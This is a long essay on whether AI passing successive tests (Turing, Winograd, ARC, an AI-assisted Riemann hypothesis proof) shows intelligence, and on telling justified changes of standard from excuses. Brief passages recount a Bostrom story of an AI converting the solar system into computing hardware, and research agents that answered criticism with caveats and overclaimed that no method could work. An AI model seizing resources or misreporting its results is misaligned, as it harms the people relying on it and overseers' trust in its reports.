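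Some critics had questioned what passing the Turing test would show before GPT-4.5 passed it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Science* in 2024 that fluent language, like chess, may not be good evidence of general intelligence, and that people's idea of intelligence shifts as machines show what they can do without it. She also told Communications of the ACM that Turing had meant his game as a way to think about machine intelligence, not as a well-defined exam. She published both points before GPT-4.5 took the test, so she didn't invent them to explain away the result.

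François Chollet, then at Google, objected in the same article that the test rewards deceiving people. He thought a better test would measure how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. He had designed one, called ARC, in which the solver sees how a few coloured grids change and has to work out the rule. He said that the best AI scored roughly 30% and people 80%, and that language models had no ability to adapt. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC, and 88% when it could use far more computing power. Chollet called this a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but not general intelligence, because o3 still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. His opinion of what the models could do had changed a great deal, more than most experts' opinions changed in response to the Turing test.

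Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) reports Deni Ellis Béchard's complaint in Scientific American that GPT-4.5's pass "barely made the news". It sets this beside an old complaint from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. Another possible explanation for the lack of attention is that by 2025 hundreds of millions of people had been talking to chatbots for two years and already knew that the machines could chat.

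Rapaport sets out the disagreement as three claims that can't all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models only stitch together likely sequences of words and don't think. At least one must be false, so the probabilities a consistent person gives to each being false must add up to at least 100%. Someone who is 90% sure of the first claim and 90% sure of the third can be at most 20% sure that the models pass. If Jones and Bergen's results then raise that 20% to 95%, the person's confidence in at least one of the other two claims has to fall to 52.5% or lower.

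Rapaport observed in January 2025, shortly before the new results, that ordinary users tend to drop the third claim and treat the models as intelligent, while many experts deny that the models have passed. He thinks what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people believe a machine has it, because those who believe it will act on the machine's output.

That makes Turing's second prediction more interesting, and it has only half come true. People now say that a chatbot is thinking about their question, and some companies display the word "thinking" while users wait. But anyone who says in public that a machine thinks, and means it, should still expect someone to contradict them.

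### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that a machine couldn't pass by charm or evasion. In 2011 he proposed asking it what pronouns refer to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" changes to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque named these pairs of sentences *Winograd schemas* after Terry Winograd, who had used one in 1972. In Winograd's example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either fear or advocate violence.

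Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the rules in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). The answers had to be obvious to people, but impossible to work out from grammar or the meanings of single words. The questions also had to be "Google-proof", meaning nobody could answer them by counting which words tend to appear together in a large collection of text. Both versions of the trophy sentence have the same grammar, so it seemed that a machine would have to know that big things don't fit into small ones. The three claimed that anything that answered such questions correctly would very probably be behaving in a way we would call thinking in a person. Like Turing, they left aside whether it would really be thinking.

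At first the test looked as hard as they had hoped. A 2016 competition offered a $25,000 prize for scoring 90%, and the best entry scored 58%. Then researchers tried language models trained to predict missing or upcoming words from enormous amounts of text. One simple method is to replace the pronoun with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and see which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. In early 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 got about 71% of a standard set of 273 questions right. Later that year a model called RoBERTa, which had also been trained on some 40,000 similar questions, got 90%.

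In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Davis and Morgenstern, writing with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gary Marcus, accepted that AI systems had passed the test but denied that this meant they had common sense. They found that models that did very well on pronouns often failed at other things common sense should make possible, such as following what happens in a short story. They concluded that success at a narrow task is poor evidence of a broad ability, even if the two seem to go together closely in people.

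Other researchers had found faults in the questions. Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that about one in seven of the 273 questions could be answered by word association alone. If a sentence mentions a lion and a zebra and calls one of them a predator, a model can choose the lion just because "lion" appears more often with "predator" in text. Yanai Elazar and colleagues then gave credit only when a model answered both questions in a pair correctly, which lowers the score expected from random guessing from 50% to 25%. Under this scoring, and with easier clues removed, models without special training did little better than chance.

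Those faults don't explain everything, because a model that gets 90% of single questions right must get at least 80% of complete pairs right. RoBERTa had certainly learned something about trophies and suitcases. The designers had made it extremely unlikely that a machine would pass by guessing or by simple word counts, and they wrongly assumed that this made it extremely unlikely to pass without common sense. In 2012 nobody had allowed for a model that has read billions of sentences, which is neither guessing nor merely counting neighbouring words.

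The 2023 verdict is about models from 2019. Today's models pass far harder tests of everyday reasoning, and a person may well think they have common sense. But their ability to resolve pronouns can no longer be the reason, since RoBERTa could do that too.

### What people said a great proof would show

Proving the Riemann hypothesis looked like a better test than any of these. An AI could not do it through small talk, and no one could suspect it of copying a proof from its training data, because none had been found in 167 years. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields medalist, explained in March 2026 why mathematicians prize such problems. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Terence Tao*, that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked. On that view, finding a proof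 would require a deep new idea.

In the same interview, Tao said he thought AI lacked the ability to build slowly on partial progress, as two people do when they try an idea, see how it fails and adjust it. He compared the models of early 2026 to jumping machines that either cleared a wall or fell back to where they started, and in a new session they had forgotten the attempt. When researchers tried AI systematically on the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it solved perhaps 1% or 2% of them. Tao thought an AI might get lucky and solve a very prestigious problem through a shortcut that everyone had missed, and that the publicity would lead people to overestimate what AI could do.

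Most people outside mathematics assumed they would not have to think about such a proof. In May 2026, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* called the hypothesis "the sort of fortress that AI was never expected to invade".

In December 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that the news was bound to come at some point, so they should feel that way now instead of acting surprised later. This is I. J. Good's device of imaginary results, except that readers imagine a feeling instead of estimating a probability.

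Gary Marcus had made the opposite commitment earlier in 2026. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus listed correct solutions to open mathematical problems among the successes that people were mistaking for general intelligence. They argued that general intelligence had always meant flexible competence across many unfamiliar situations, so success on particular tasks, however impressive, was not enough. In their view, people who now inferred it from test scores had changed the definition.

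In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about distances between points on a plane. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel acknowledges that producing new knowledge had been his highest bar for AI, and that this result cleared it. He then asks for a control. A mathematician had got the same result from a model already on sale, so the discovery might reflect a wide search over many problems, or one unusually easy problem, rather than a new level of ability. Hoel's subtitle calls the argument pure human "copium", slang for a comforting excuse, but the request was sensible. If older models could have disproved the conjecture, the result is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, though equally good evidence of what AI can do.

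### What they said in November

When Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude, people in the AI industry drew the largest conclusions. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports an argument by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. He considers a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the greatest intellectual feat ever, greater than building the atomic bomb. He concludes that AI has exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every field. He thinks missing knowledge and context hold it back elsewhere, rather than a lack of raw intelligence, and he expects models to automate AI research soon.

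Wang's argument depends on a single scale of difficulty, with the Riemann hypothesis at the top and everything else below it. Difficulty often works that way for people. Chess was near the top of the same scale in 1979, but Deep Blue mastered it and could do none of the easier tasks. Claude can obviously do many of them, so the comparison with Deep Blue is unfair, but we know that from watching Claude do other things and not from the proof.

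NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun's reply to Musk that we apparently have superintelligence but no car that can drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours. Other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's argument counts against the claim that AI surpasses people at everything, but not against the claim that it surpasses them at mathematics. The mathematician Kit Yates calls mathematics arguably the hardest of human mental endeavours in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

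Marcus kept to his earlier position. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AGI has arrived. His main reason is that Alpöge, an exceptionally good mathematician, guided the work for months, and that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed him. By that reasoning, Andrew Wiles would lack general intelligence too, because he needed help from his former student Richard Taylor to repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

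Marcus has a stronger case if he is arguing about how to share the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaided proof is 50 times as probable from a system with a leading mathematician's ability as from one without it. If a leading mathematician chooses the approach, a weaker system might contribute enough to succeed, and the ratio could drop to 6. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* quotes the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the mathematician and the AI to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge himself gives the AI most of the credit for finishing the proof.

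So Marcus had been badly wrong about how soon AI would do mathematics of this kind, and entirely consistent about what it would show.

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously capable AI. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him comparing the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. His 2024 message supports his claim, but only as far as his own views go. Some of the hypothesis's fame in discussions of AI comes from a 2014 story by Nick Bostrom, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls. In it, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the hypothesis. The story is about an AI with a badly chosen goal, not about what success would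 show.

Yudkowsky now expects the methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI takes that possibility seriously, but also the possibility that this kind of ability will hardly extend beyond mathematics and code, so that models that solve the hardest problems in the world still struggle to plan a wedding. Under both views, AI becomes very good at tasks that a computer can mark, but they differ over how much of life consists of such tasks.

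Mowshowitz reports that he passed Yudkowsky's test. He felt only a small lurch at the news and mostly didn't change his views, because earlier results in mathematics had already changed them. This fits his advice from December 2024 to feel the shock at once and then undo a little of it for each day the expected date moved later. But someone who was always sure that a proof would come, and expected it around 2035, still learned in November 2026 that their date was wrong. The advice to react early doesn't account for the date, which Mowshowitz admits surprised him.

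Others bet in a prediction market on whether anyone would settle P versus NP, another famous open problem, before 2028, and within a week they raised the price from 5% to more than 50%. By the averaging rule, traders who believed the probability was 5% should have given such a rise at most a 10% chance. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

Hoel's *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, describes a walk with his five-year-old son and makes no argument this time. The two had been doing twenty minutes of mathematics a day for most of a year. That evening the boy asked whether they would do some, and Hoel said maybe tomorrow. He writes that they won't do any tomorrow either.

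### Correct, but does it explain anything?

Many mathematicians cared less about whether Claude was intelligent than about whether they had gained anything. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge had a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it "slop" and declined to publish it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the code, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the question in mathematics is why, and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

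Mathematicians held this standard long before the proof, so it was not invented to deny the machine credit. As The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* notes, William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether people come to understand mathematics better. Two months before the proof, Cohn (2026) argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that academic mathematics aims at understanding, and that answers are useful but not the goal. Mathematicians made much the same complaint in 1976 about the computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem.

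But the standard measures a proof's value to people, not the intelligence of whoever produced it. If a brilliant recluse left behind an illegible proof, mathematicians would be disappointed in the same way, but they wouldn't think the recluse stupid.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and propose changing what counts as an ideal proof. They acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard a complete formal proof, with every step explicit enough for a machine to check, as the gold standard. Now that AI produces these in large numbers, they want the ideal to require that a proof be intelligible and easy to share. They have a good historical case, since until recently nobody could prove a theorem without understanding why it was true, so mathematicians never had to say whether they valued the proof or the understanding. But they openly say that the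 growing number of AI proofs prompted the new definition.

Tao was less worried in March. He told Patel that once a formal proof exists, people can study each step separately, remove what isn't needed and have other AI systems rewrite it. If he is right, the proof's obscurity is temporary.

The Clay Mathematics Institute faces the same difficulty. In 2000 it promised $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before AI and the institute hasn't decided whether to pay. The people who wrote the rules knew what achievement they wanted to reward, but hadn't imagined anyone reaching it with AI.

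A few people denied that the proof was correct. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* follows a self-described physics graduate student who said on the day of the release that she had found a possibly fatal flaw. The next day, the organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof. Two days later she repeated her claim, and accounts with large followings among AI sceptics shared it. The sceptics had little excuse by then, because several independent checking programs had accepted every step. The proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had bugs that let through the same error.

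### Routes, proxies and resistance

Of these four tests, the Winograd challenge is the clearest case of success by an unforeseen method, because its designers had considered statistical methods and believed they had ruled them out. Deep Blue's method was already known, since Claude Shannon had described in 1950 how to play chess by searching through moves. Hofstadter knew about search but thought it could never be enough. In both cases, people had looked at how humans do the task and assumed that a machine would need the same abilities.

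People had evidence long before GPT-4.5 that the five-minute Turing test was a poor proxy for intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed to find people confiding in it. His secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. If a few dozen rules could have that effect, a short conversation could not separate machines that understand from machines that don't.

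People resisted good evidence about both chess and the Riemann hypothesis, most strongly on the plain facts. Kasparov suspected a hidden grandmaster, and some sceptics trusted a lone critic over several proof checkers. It is harder to say that anyone resisted good evidence of intelligence, because these people meant different things by "intelligence". The proof is very strong evidence that Claude can do mathematics at the highest level with a good partner. Anyone who still maintains that Claude only repeats what it has read is resisting that evidence, though a person can accept it and still say that Claude may be hopeless at other things, such as weddings.

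Each of the conditional judgements also linked the test to a further ability that people can look for directly. Hofstadter expected a chess champion to be able to hold a conversation, but Deep Blue could not. Levesque and his colleagues expected a program that could resolve the pronouns to have common sense, but the first models to succeed had too little of it. Tao's remark linked the Riemann hypothesis to new mathematics, which people have only begun to look for.

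Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz reproduces, suggests a new connection more than a new theory. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis by using functions that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and says he guided the work to the right setting for the full version. There the ideas led him and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. He credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, which grows as the square root of the range of numbers in question. He expects that detail to astonish other mathematicians.

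He works for the company that made Claude, and outside experts have been more cautious. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof appears to use completely different ingredients from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, which mostly combined ideas people had already tried. His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. If experts find a deep new idea that Claude supplied, people who said only such an idea would show intelligence will have to credit a machine with one. If the proof turns out to be only familiar tools combined on an enormous scale, then proving the hypothesis, like playing chess well, will have required less than people believed.

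## Telling a justified change of standard from an excuse

When people decide that a task required less intelligence than they believed, they may have learned something about the task, or they may be protecting an opinion. People who raise the standard for intelligence after a machine has met the earlier one are *moving the goalposts*. Once machines have an ability, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a habit computer scientists call the *AI effect*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

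Deni Ellis Béchard built his complaint in Scientific American around a friend who thinks AI is already humanlike, and who argues that most people in 1995 would agree if they could see today's systems. Béchard takes his explanation for the change from Douglas Hofstadter. When a machine acquires an ability that people thought only humans had, they demote it to a mechanical skill so that humans stay special. (Hofstadter had demoted chess himself.)

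A visitor from 1995 would have missed thirty years in which machines mastered chess and learned to work out what pronouns refer to, without gaining the other abilities people expected to come with these skills. Inferring common sense from fluent conversation was reasonable in 1995 but is less reasonable now. The friend's argument is still attractive because the visitor would have no published opinions to defend.

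Béchard concedes that something is still missing, and cites a 2025 Stanford report that found AI struggling with complex reasoning. A year after his article, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had said that AI lacked complex reasoning must now either accept that machines have a good deal of it or explain why the proof doesn't count.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended changing standards when GPT-3 was still new. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had been collecting common-sense questions that it got wrong, and others expected larger models to get them right. Pinker replied that scientists build more sensitive instruments as they learn more, rather than keeping one benchmark for an empirical question forever. He was asking whether people's ability to use language works like GPT-3, and he pointed out that GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of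 continuous speech, while children get pretty good in three years. Better answers to Marcus and Davis's questions would not remove that difference. His reply is less convincing as a defence of doubts about what models would be able to do, because he also remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, and people now use its successors for both.

Sometimes a machine's success reveals a standard that people held without noticing. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay by a university teacher, describes a student in a class on AI companions who had made friends online entirely through text, so an AI that writes well might seem to qualify as a friend too. The student then realised they had always expected to meet these friends if one of them happened to travel nearby, and would have been hurt otherwise.

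### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI has already reached general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account, they rely on three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that any standard that counts individual people as generally intelligent must count those models too.

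They also complain that industry leaders often demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which no one requires of an individual person. This is a fair objection to Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI. If general intelligence requires the ability to produce a theory like general relativity, hardly anyone alive has it.

Their tiers are weaker as evidence. In people, the abilities in a tier usually come with many others, so an examiner who tests a few can infer the rest. The Winograd challenge showed that this inference can fail for a machine. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, also objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many people use "AGI" for a system that could do most jobs, and someone can accept that a model has broad abilities without accepting that it could do most jobs.

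Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist who designed the programming language Eiffel, thinks the doubters have to prove their case. In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, he writes that modern AI gives every sign of intelligence, so anyone who denies it should design a clear experiment in which people succeed and the machines fail. He compares the denial to arguing that an airliner can't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison in 1996 to make nearly the opposite point, that a machine can play chess without thinking deeply. The comparison can't settle whether thinking is like flying, which a machine can do without flapping, or like flapping, which is only one way to fly.

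In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) accepts that he has moved the goalposts and argues that he was right to. He writes that if he had been shown Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It hadn't, and he concludes that work requires more than he had realised, especially the ability to keep learning on the job. He expects to move the goalposts again. By 2030, he predicts, AI companies will have made significant progress on learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but they won't have automated all knowledge work, and he will be saying that AI still needs "X, Y, and Z". His forecasts about revenue and jobs could turn out wrong, but X, Y and Z could explain any shortfall because he hasn't said what they are.

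In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks where it isn't.

### Neptune, Vulcan and the epicycles

Scientists also adjust their claims when the facts don't fit. Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good adjustments from bad ones. He described a research programme as a *hard core* of claims its supporters won't give up and a surrounding *protective belt* of assumptions they are willing to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that he called a change *theoretically progressive* if it predicts some new and unexpected fact, and *empirically progressive* if observers later confirm such a fact. He called a programme *degenerating* if its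 changes only accommodate its failures.

When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers protected Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, but they also said where it should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting. Vulcan was still a respectable proposal because people could look for it and fail to find it.

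The usual example of a degenerating change is the *epicycle*. To explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe had each planet travel on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved along a larger one. They chose the sizes and speeds to match their observations. Copernicus's system needs no such adjustment, because the backward motion appears whenever the Earth passes another planet. But the astronomy of epicycles also produced some successful new predictions, and the calculations that led to the discovery of Neptune used some false assumptions, so a new prediction that comes true is good evidence for a revision but not proof.

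*Summits and Goalposts* applies Lakatos's distinction to ARC, the puzzles that François Chollet based on his theory of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. After models did well on the first version, he and his colleagues released a second in 2025, which tested how well a solver interprets symbols and combines rules. The third version, released in March 2026, requires a solver to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal. GPT-5.5 at first scored 0.43% on it. The essay calls these changes progressive because each version defines success in advance.

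That is mostly right, but people who design a new test can try their puzzles on current models and keep the ones the models fail, so it isn't surprising that each version starts out hard for machines. Chollet's theory also implies that models that fail his puzzles will struggle with unfamiliar work elsewhere, and that prediction could more easily turn out to be wrong.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the journalist Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". A model's success can't count against a flat denial like this unless Harper also says what a model without understanding will be unable to do.

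### Explanations that fit too well

A critic who has watched a machine pass a test can always find a standard that it doesn't meet, so a standard that fits everything seen so far may be worth little. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain why using two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data before she proposes a theory that fits it. A theory with enough adjustable parts can *overfit*, which means it also fits the accidents and errors in the data and so is worse at predicting anything new. Penny's success is evidence that she avoided this, while Annie could have achieved her good fit with or without overfitting.

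They measure the risk with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a theory will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parts, and a higher score is better. Suppose, in an invented example, that AI has attempted 20 tasks and passed 12. One critic holds that machines fail at anything requiring thought, and after each pass adds that the task didn't require any. These 12 exceptions make the critic's view fit all 20 results perfectly, so the first term is 0, but each exception counts as an adjustable part, so the score is −12. A rival says that machines pass the tasks a computer can mark and fail the others, which is right 17 times out of 20. The rival adjusts only one number, the rule's accuracy, and scores about −8.5 − 1 = −9.5. The rival's rule fits less well but should predict better. Counting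 exceptions is only a rough way to apply Akaike's formula, but the problem is clear even without the formula, because the critic expected a failure before each of the 12 passes.

Hitchcock and Sober don't think predictions always count for more. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, it doesn't matter who saw the data first, and if we can compare two theories directly, we don't need to know their history. The economist John Maynard Keynes went further and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it, and that those reasons are what support the theory.

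Some explanations offered after a result are also good. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers tested general relativity by measuring how far the sun bends starlight. One set of images seemed to contradict the theory, and they discarded it because they judged that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Whether they were justified depends on how much evidence of the damage they had, which philosophers still debate. Similarly, there can be good reason to discount an AI's passing result if someone later finds leaked test answers in its training data.

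### Four checks on a current claim

Four questions help separate a justified change of standard from an excuse. Does the new standard predict something not yet known? Would the critic have counted a failure on the old test as evidence against the machine's intelligence? Do people meet the new standard? Did the critic raise the objection before the machine passed?

The distinction between a justified change of standard and an excuse can be applied to the claim that AI agents can do the engineering in AI research but not open-ended research. Agents have already beaten human experts at some automatically scored research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster, so a critic who now asks for open-ended research is setting a higher standard.

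The main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault themselves, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and badly chosen tests, and answered criticism by adding caveats. One agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and concluded that no method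 could work, which a reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

The standard did lead to a fresh prediction. Nobody knew how the agents would do, and twelve collaborators asked beforehand gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. It also has consequences for the future. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that gains on narrow tasks won't lead to explosive progress in AI. But they give no date, and two papers graded once can't show that a chasm is *growing*. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and those results could show whether it is.

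Imagining a failure on the old test helps show whether a critic would have counted it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried this as a remedy for the bias that Lord, Ross and Lepper had found among students judging studies of the death penalty. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Asking about opposite results reduced the bias more. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result. Most biased people presumably think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing different to do. The experiments show that considering the opposite makes people more even-handed, but even-handed people can still reach the wrong conclusion.

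Kapoor's group does fairly well by this standard. For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable piece of human help, and they reported a success. They also reported that nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had wrongly expected the research agents to get stuck in technical errors.

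It is less clear that anyone's opinion moved far enough in response. Suppose a critic has a credence of 0.20 that agents will soon take over AI research, gives them a 10% chance of managing the engineering alone, and would drop to 0.18 if they failed. By the averaging rule, a success must raise that credence to 0.38, because 0.1 × 0.38 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.20. People who expected a failure, and so would hardly have reacted to one, may still need to change their minds a lot after a success.

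Only some people meet the new standard. The original researchers answered the questions, but they took months and used far more computing power. No human team attempted the task in six days, so there is no direct comparison. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives. If an agent were as good as the typical researcher who submits there, both its papers would be rejected 56% of the time, so two rejections alone have a likelihood ratio of less than 2 in favour of the claim that agents can't do this work. The very low scores and the specific mistakes are better evidence for that claim. The standard is sensible for deciding whether AI can replace AI researchers, but it would be absurd as a standard for intelligence, since nearly everyone would fail it.

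The objection does seem to be older than the result. Kapoor and Narayanan say they had wanted to test open-ended research for two years, though they said so when they published the outcome. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, records their general outlook. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a potential superintelligence. Publishing that view also gave them a position to defend, as they acknowledge. They have published the reviews and want people who disagree with them to help run the next tests.

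### The same checks for enthusiasts

When an AI agent fails, people who believe in AI often blame the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and keeps it on task, rather than the model itself. Two thirds of the collaborators had said before seeing any results that a poor scaffold might explain a failure, so nobody invented this explanation afterwards to defend the agents. If it is right, a better scaffold should produce a better paper. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of the two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found more realistic data, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

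That weakens the scaffold explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the researchers spent less time refining the second setup. Enthusiasts can also say that stronger models would have succeeded. Anthropic had deliberately limited its strongest model's abilities in AI research, so the researchers couldn't test it. This doubt is reasonable, but it becomes an excuse if people repeat it for each new model that fails and never say which one should pass.

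Meyer dismisses stupid mistakes as evidence against AI because brilliant people make them too. He is right about brilliant people. Voltaire, for example, insisted that fossil shells were the remains of travellers' picnics. But by the same reasoning, a single clever answer proves little. Meyer still counts a model's good explanation of English pronouns in its favour. To be consistent, he has to look at how often models make foolish mistakes and how those mistakes compare with people's.

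Enthusiasts can also move the goalposts by narrowing "intelligence" to exclude whatever a model does badly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants, which he describes as high intelligence with low wisdom. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model's intelligence extraordinary and promised to make future models nicer to work with. If Astra had been unusually good at understanding what people meant, its admirers would surely have called that intelligence.

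The largest disagreement is over why AI hasn't transformed the economy if it is so capable. Enthusiasts often answer that businesses take years to adopt any new technology. Patel calls this "cope". He argues that companies hire new people all the time, and that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes.

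Suppose a reader is 80% confident that current models can automate most knowledge work, and 98% sure that we would see little automation so far if they couldn't. If the reader expects slow adoption, they might think little automation 90% likely even if the models are capable enough. Seeing little automation should then lower their confidence only to 79%. If Patel is right about hiring, that 90% might instead be 10%, and their confidence should fall to 29%. Little automation is therefore strong evidence about the models' abilities only for someone who already expects companies to adopt AI quickly.

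Kapoor and colleagues also expect organisations to change more slowly than the technology, so slow adoption isn't only an enthusiast's excuse. Revenue, the measure Patel uses, can understate what AI's work is worth to customers, because competition can keep prices far below that value. Patel notes that competition between AI companies is fierce.

Slow adoption can't explain much of the gap inside AI companies, which have strong reasons to use their own models. Ramez Naam found that models at Google and OpenAI reached 80% success only on very short internal tasks, which suggests that missing abilities account for at least part of the gap.

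## Committing in advance: bets, conditional forecasts and written tests

To tell whether Kapoor or Patel changed a standard for a good reason, a reader has to work out what each believed before the results came in. People can make this much easier by committing in writing beforehand. Some bet money or reputation on what AI will do. Others publish conditional forecasts, which give the credence they would hold after each possible result. Scientists can *preregister* a study, which means recording, before they see any data, how they will analyse and interpret it.

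### A professor's exams

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised Tetlock's choice of questions, bet $500 that AI would not do well in his exams. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, took the other side of the bet. Caplan argues from base rates in *AI Bet!*, where he estimates that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

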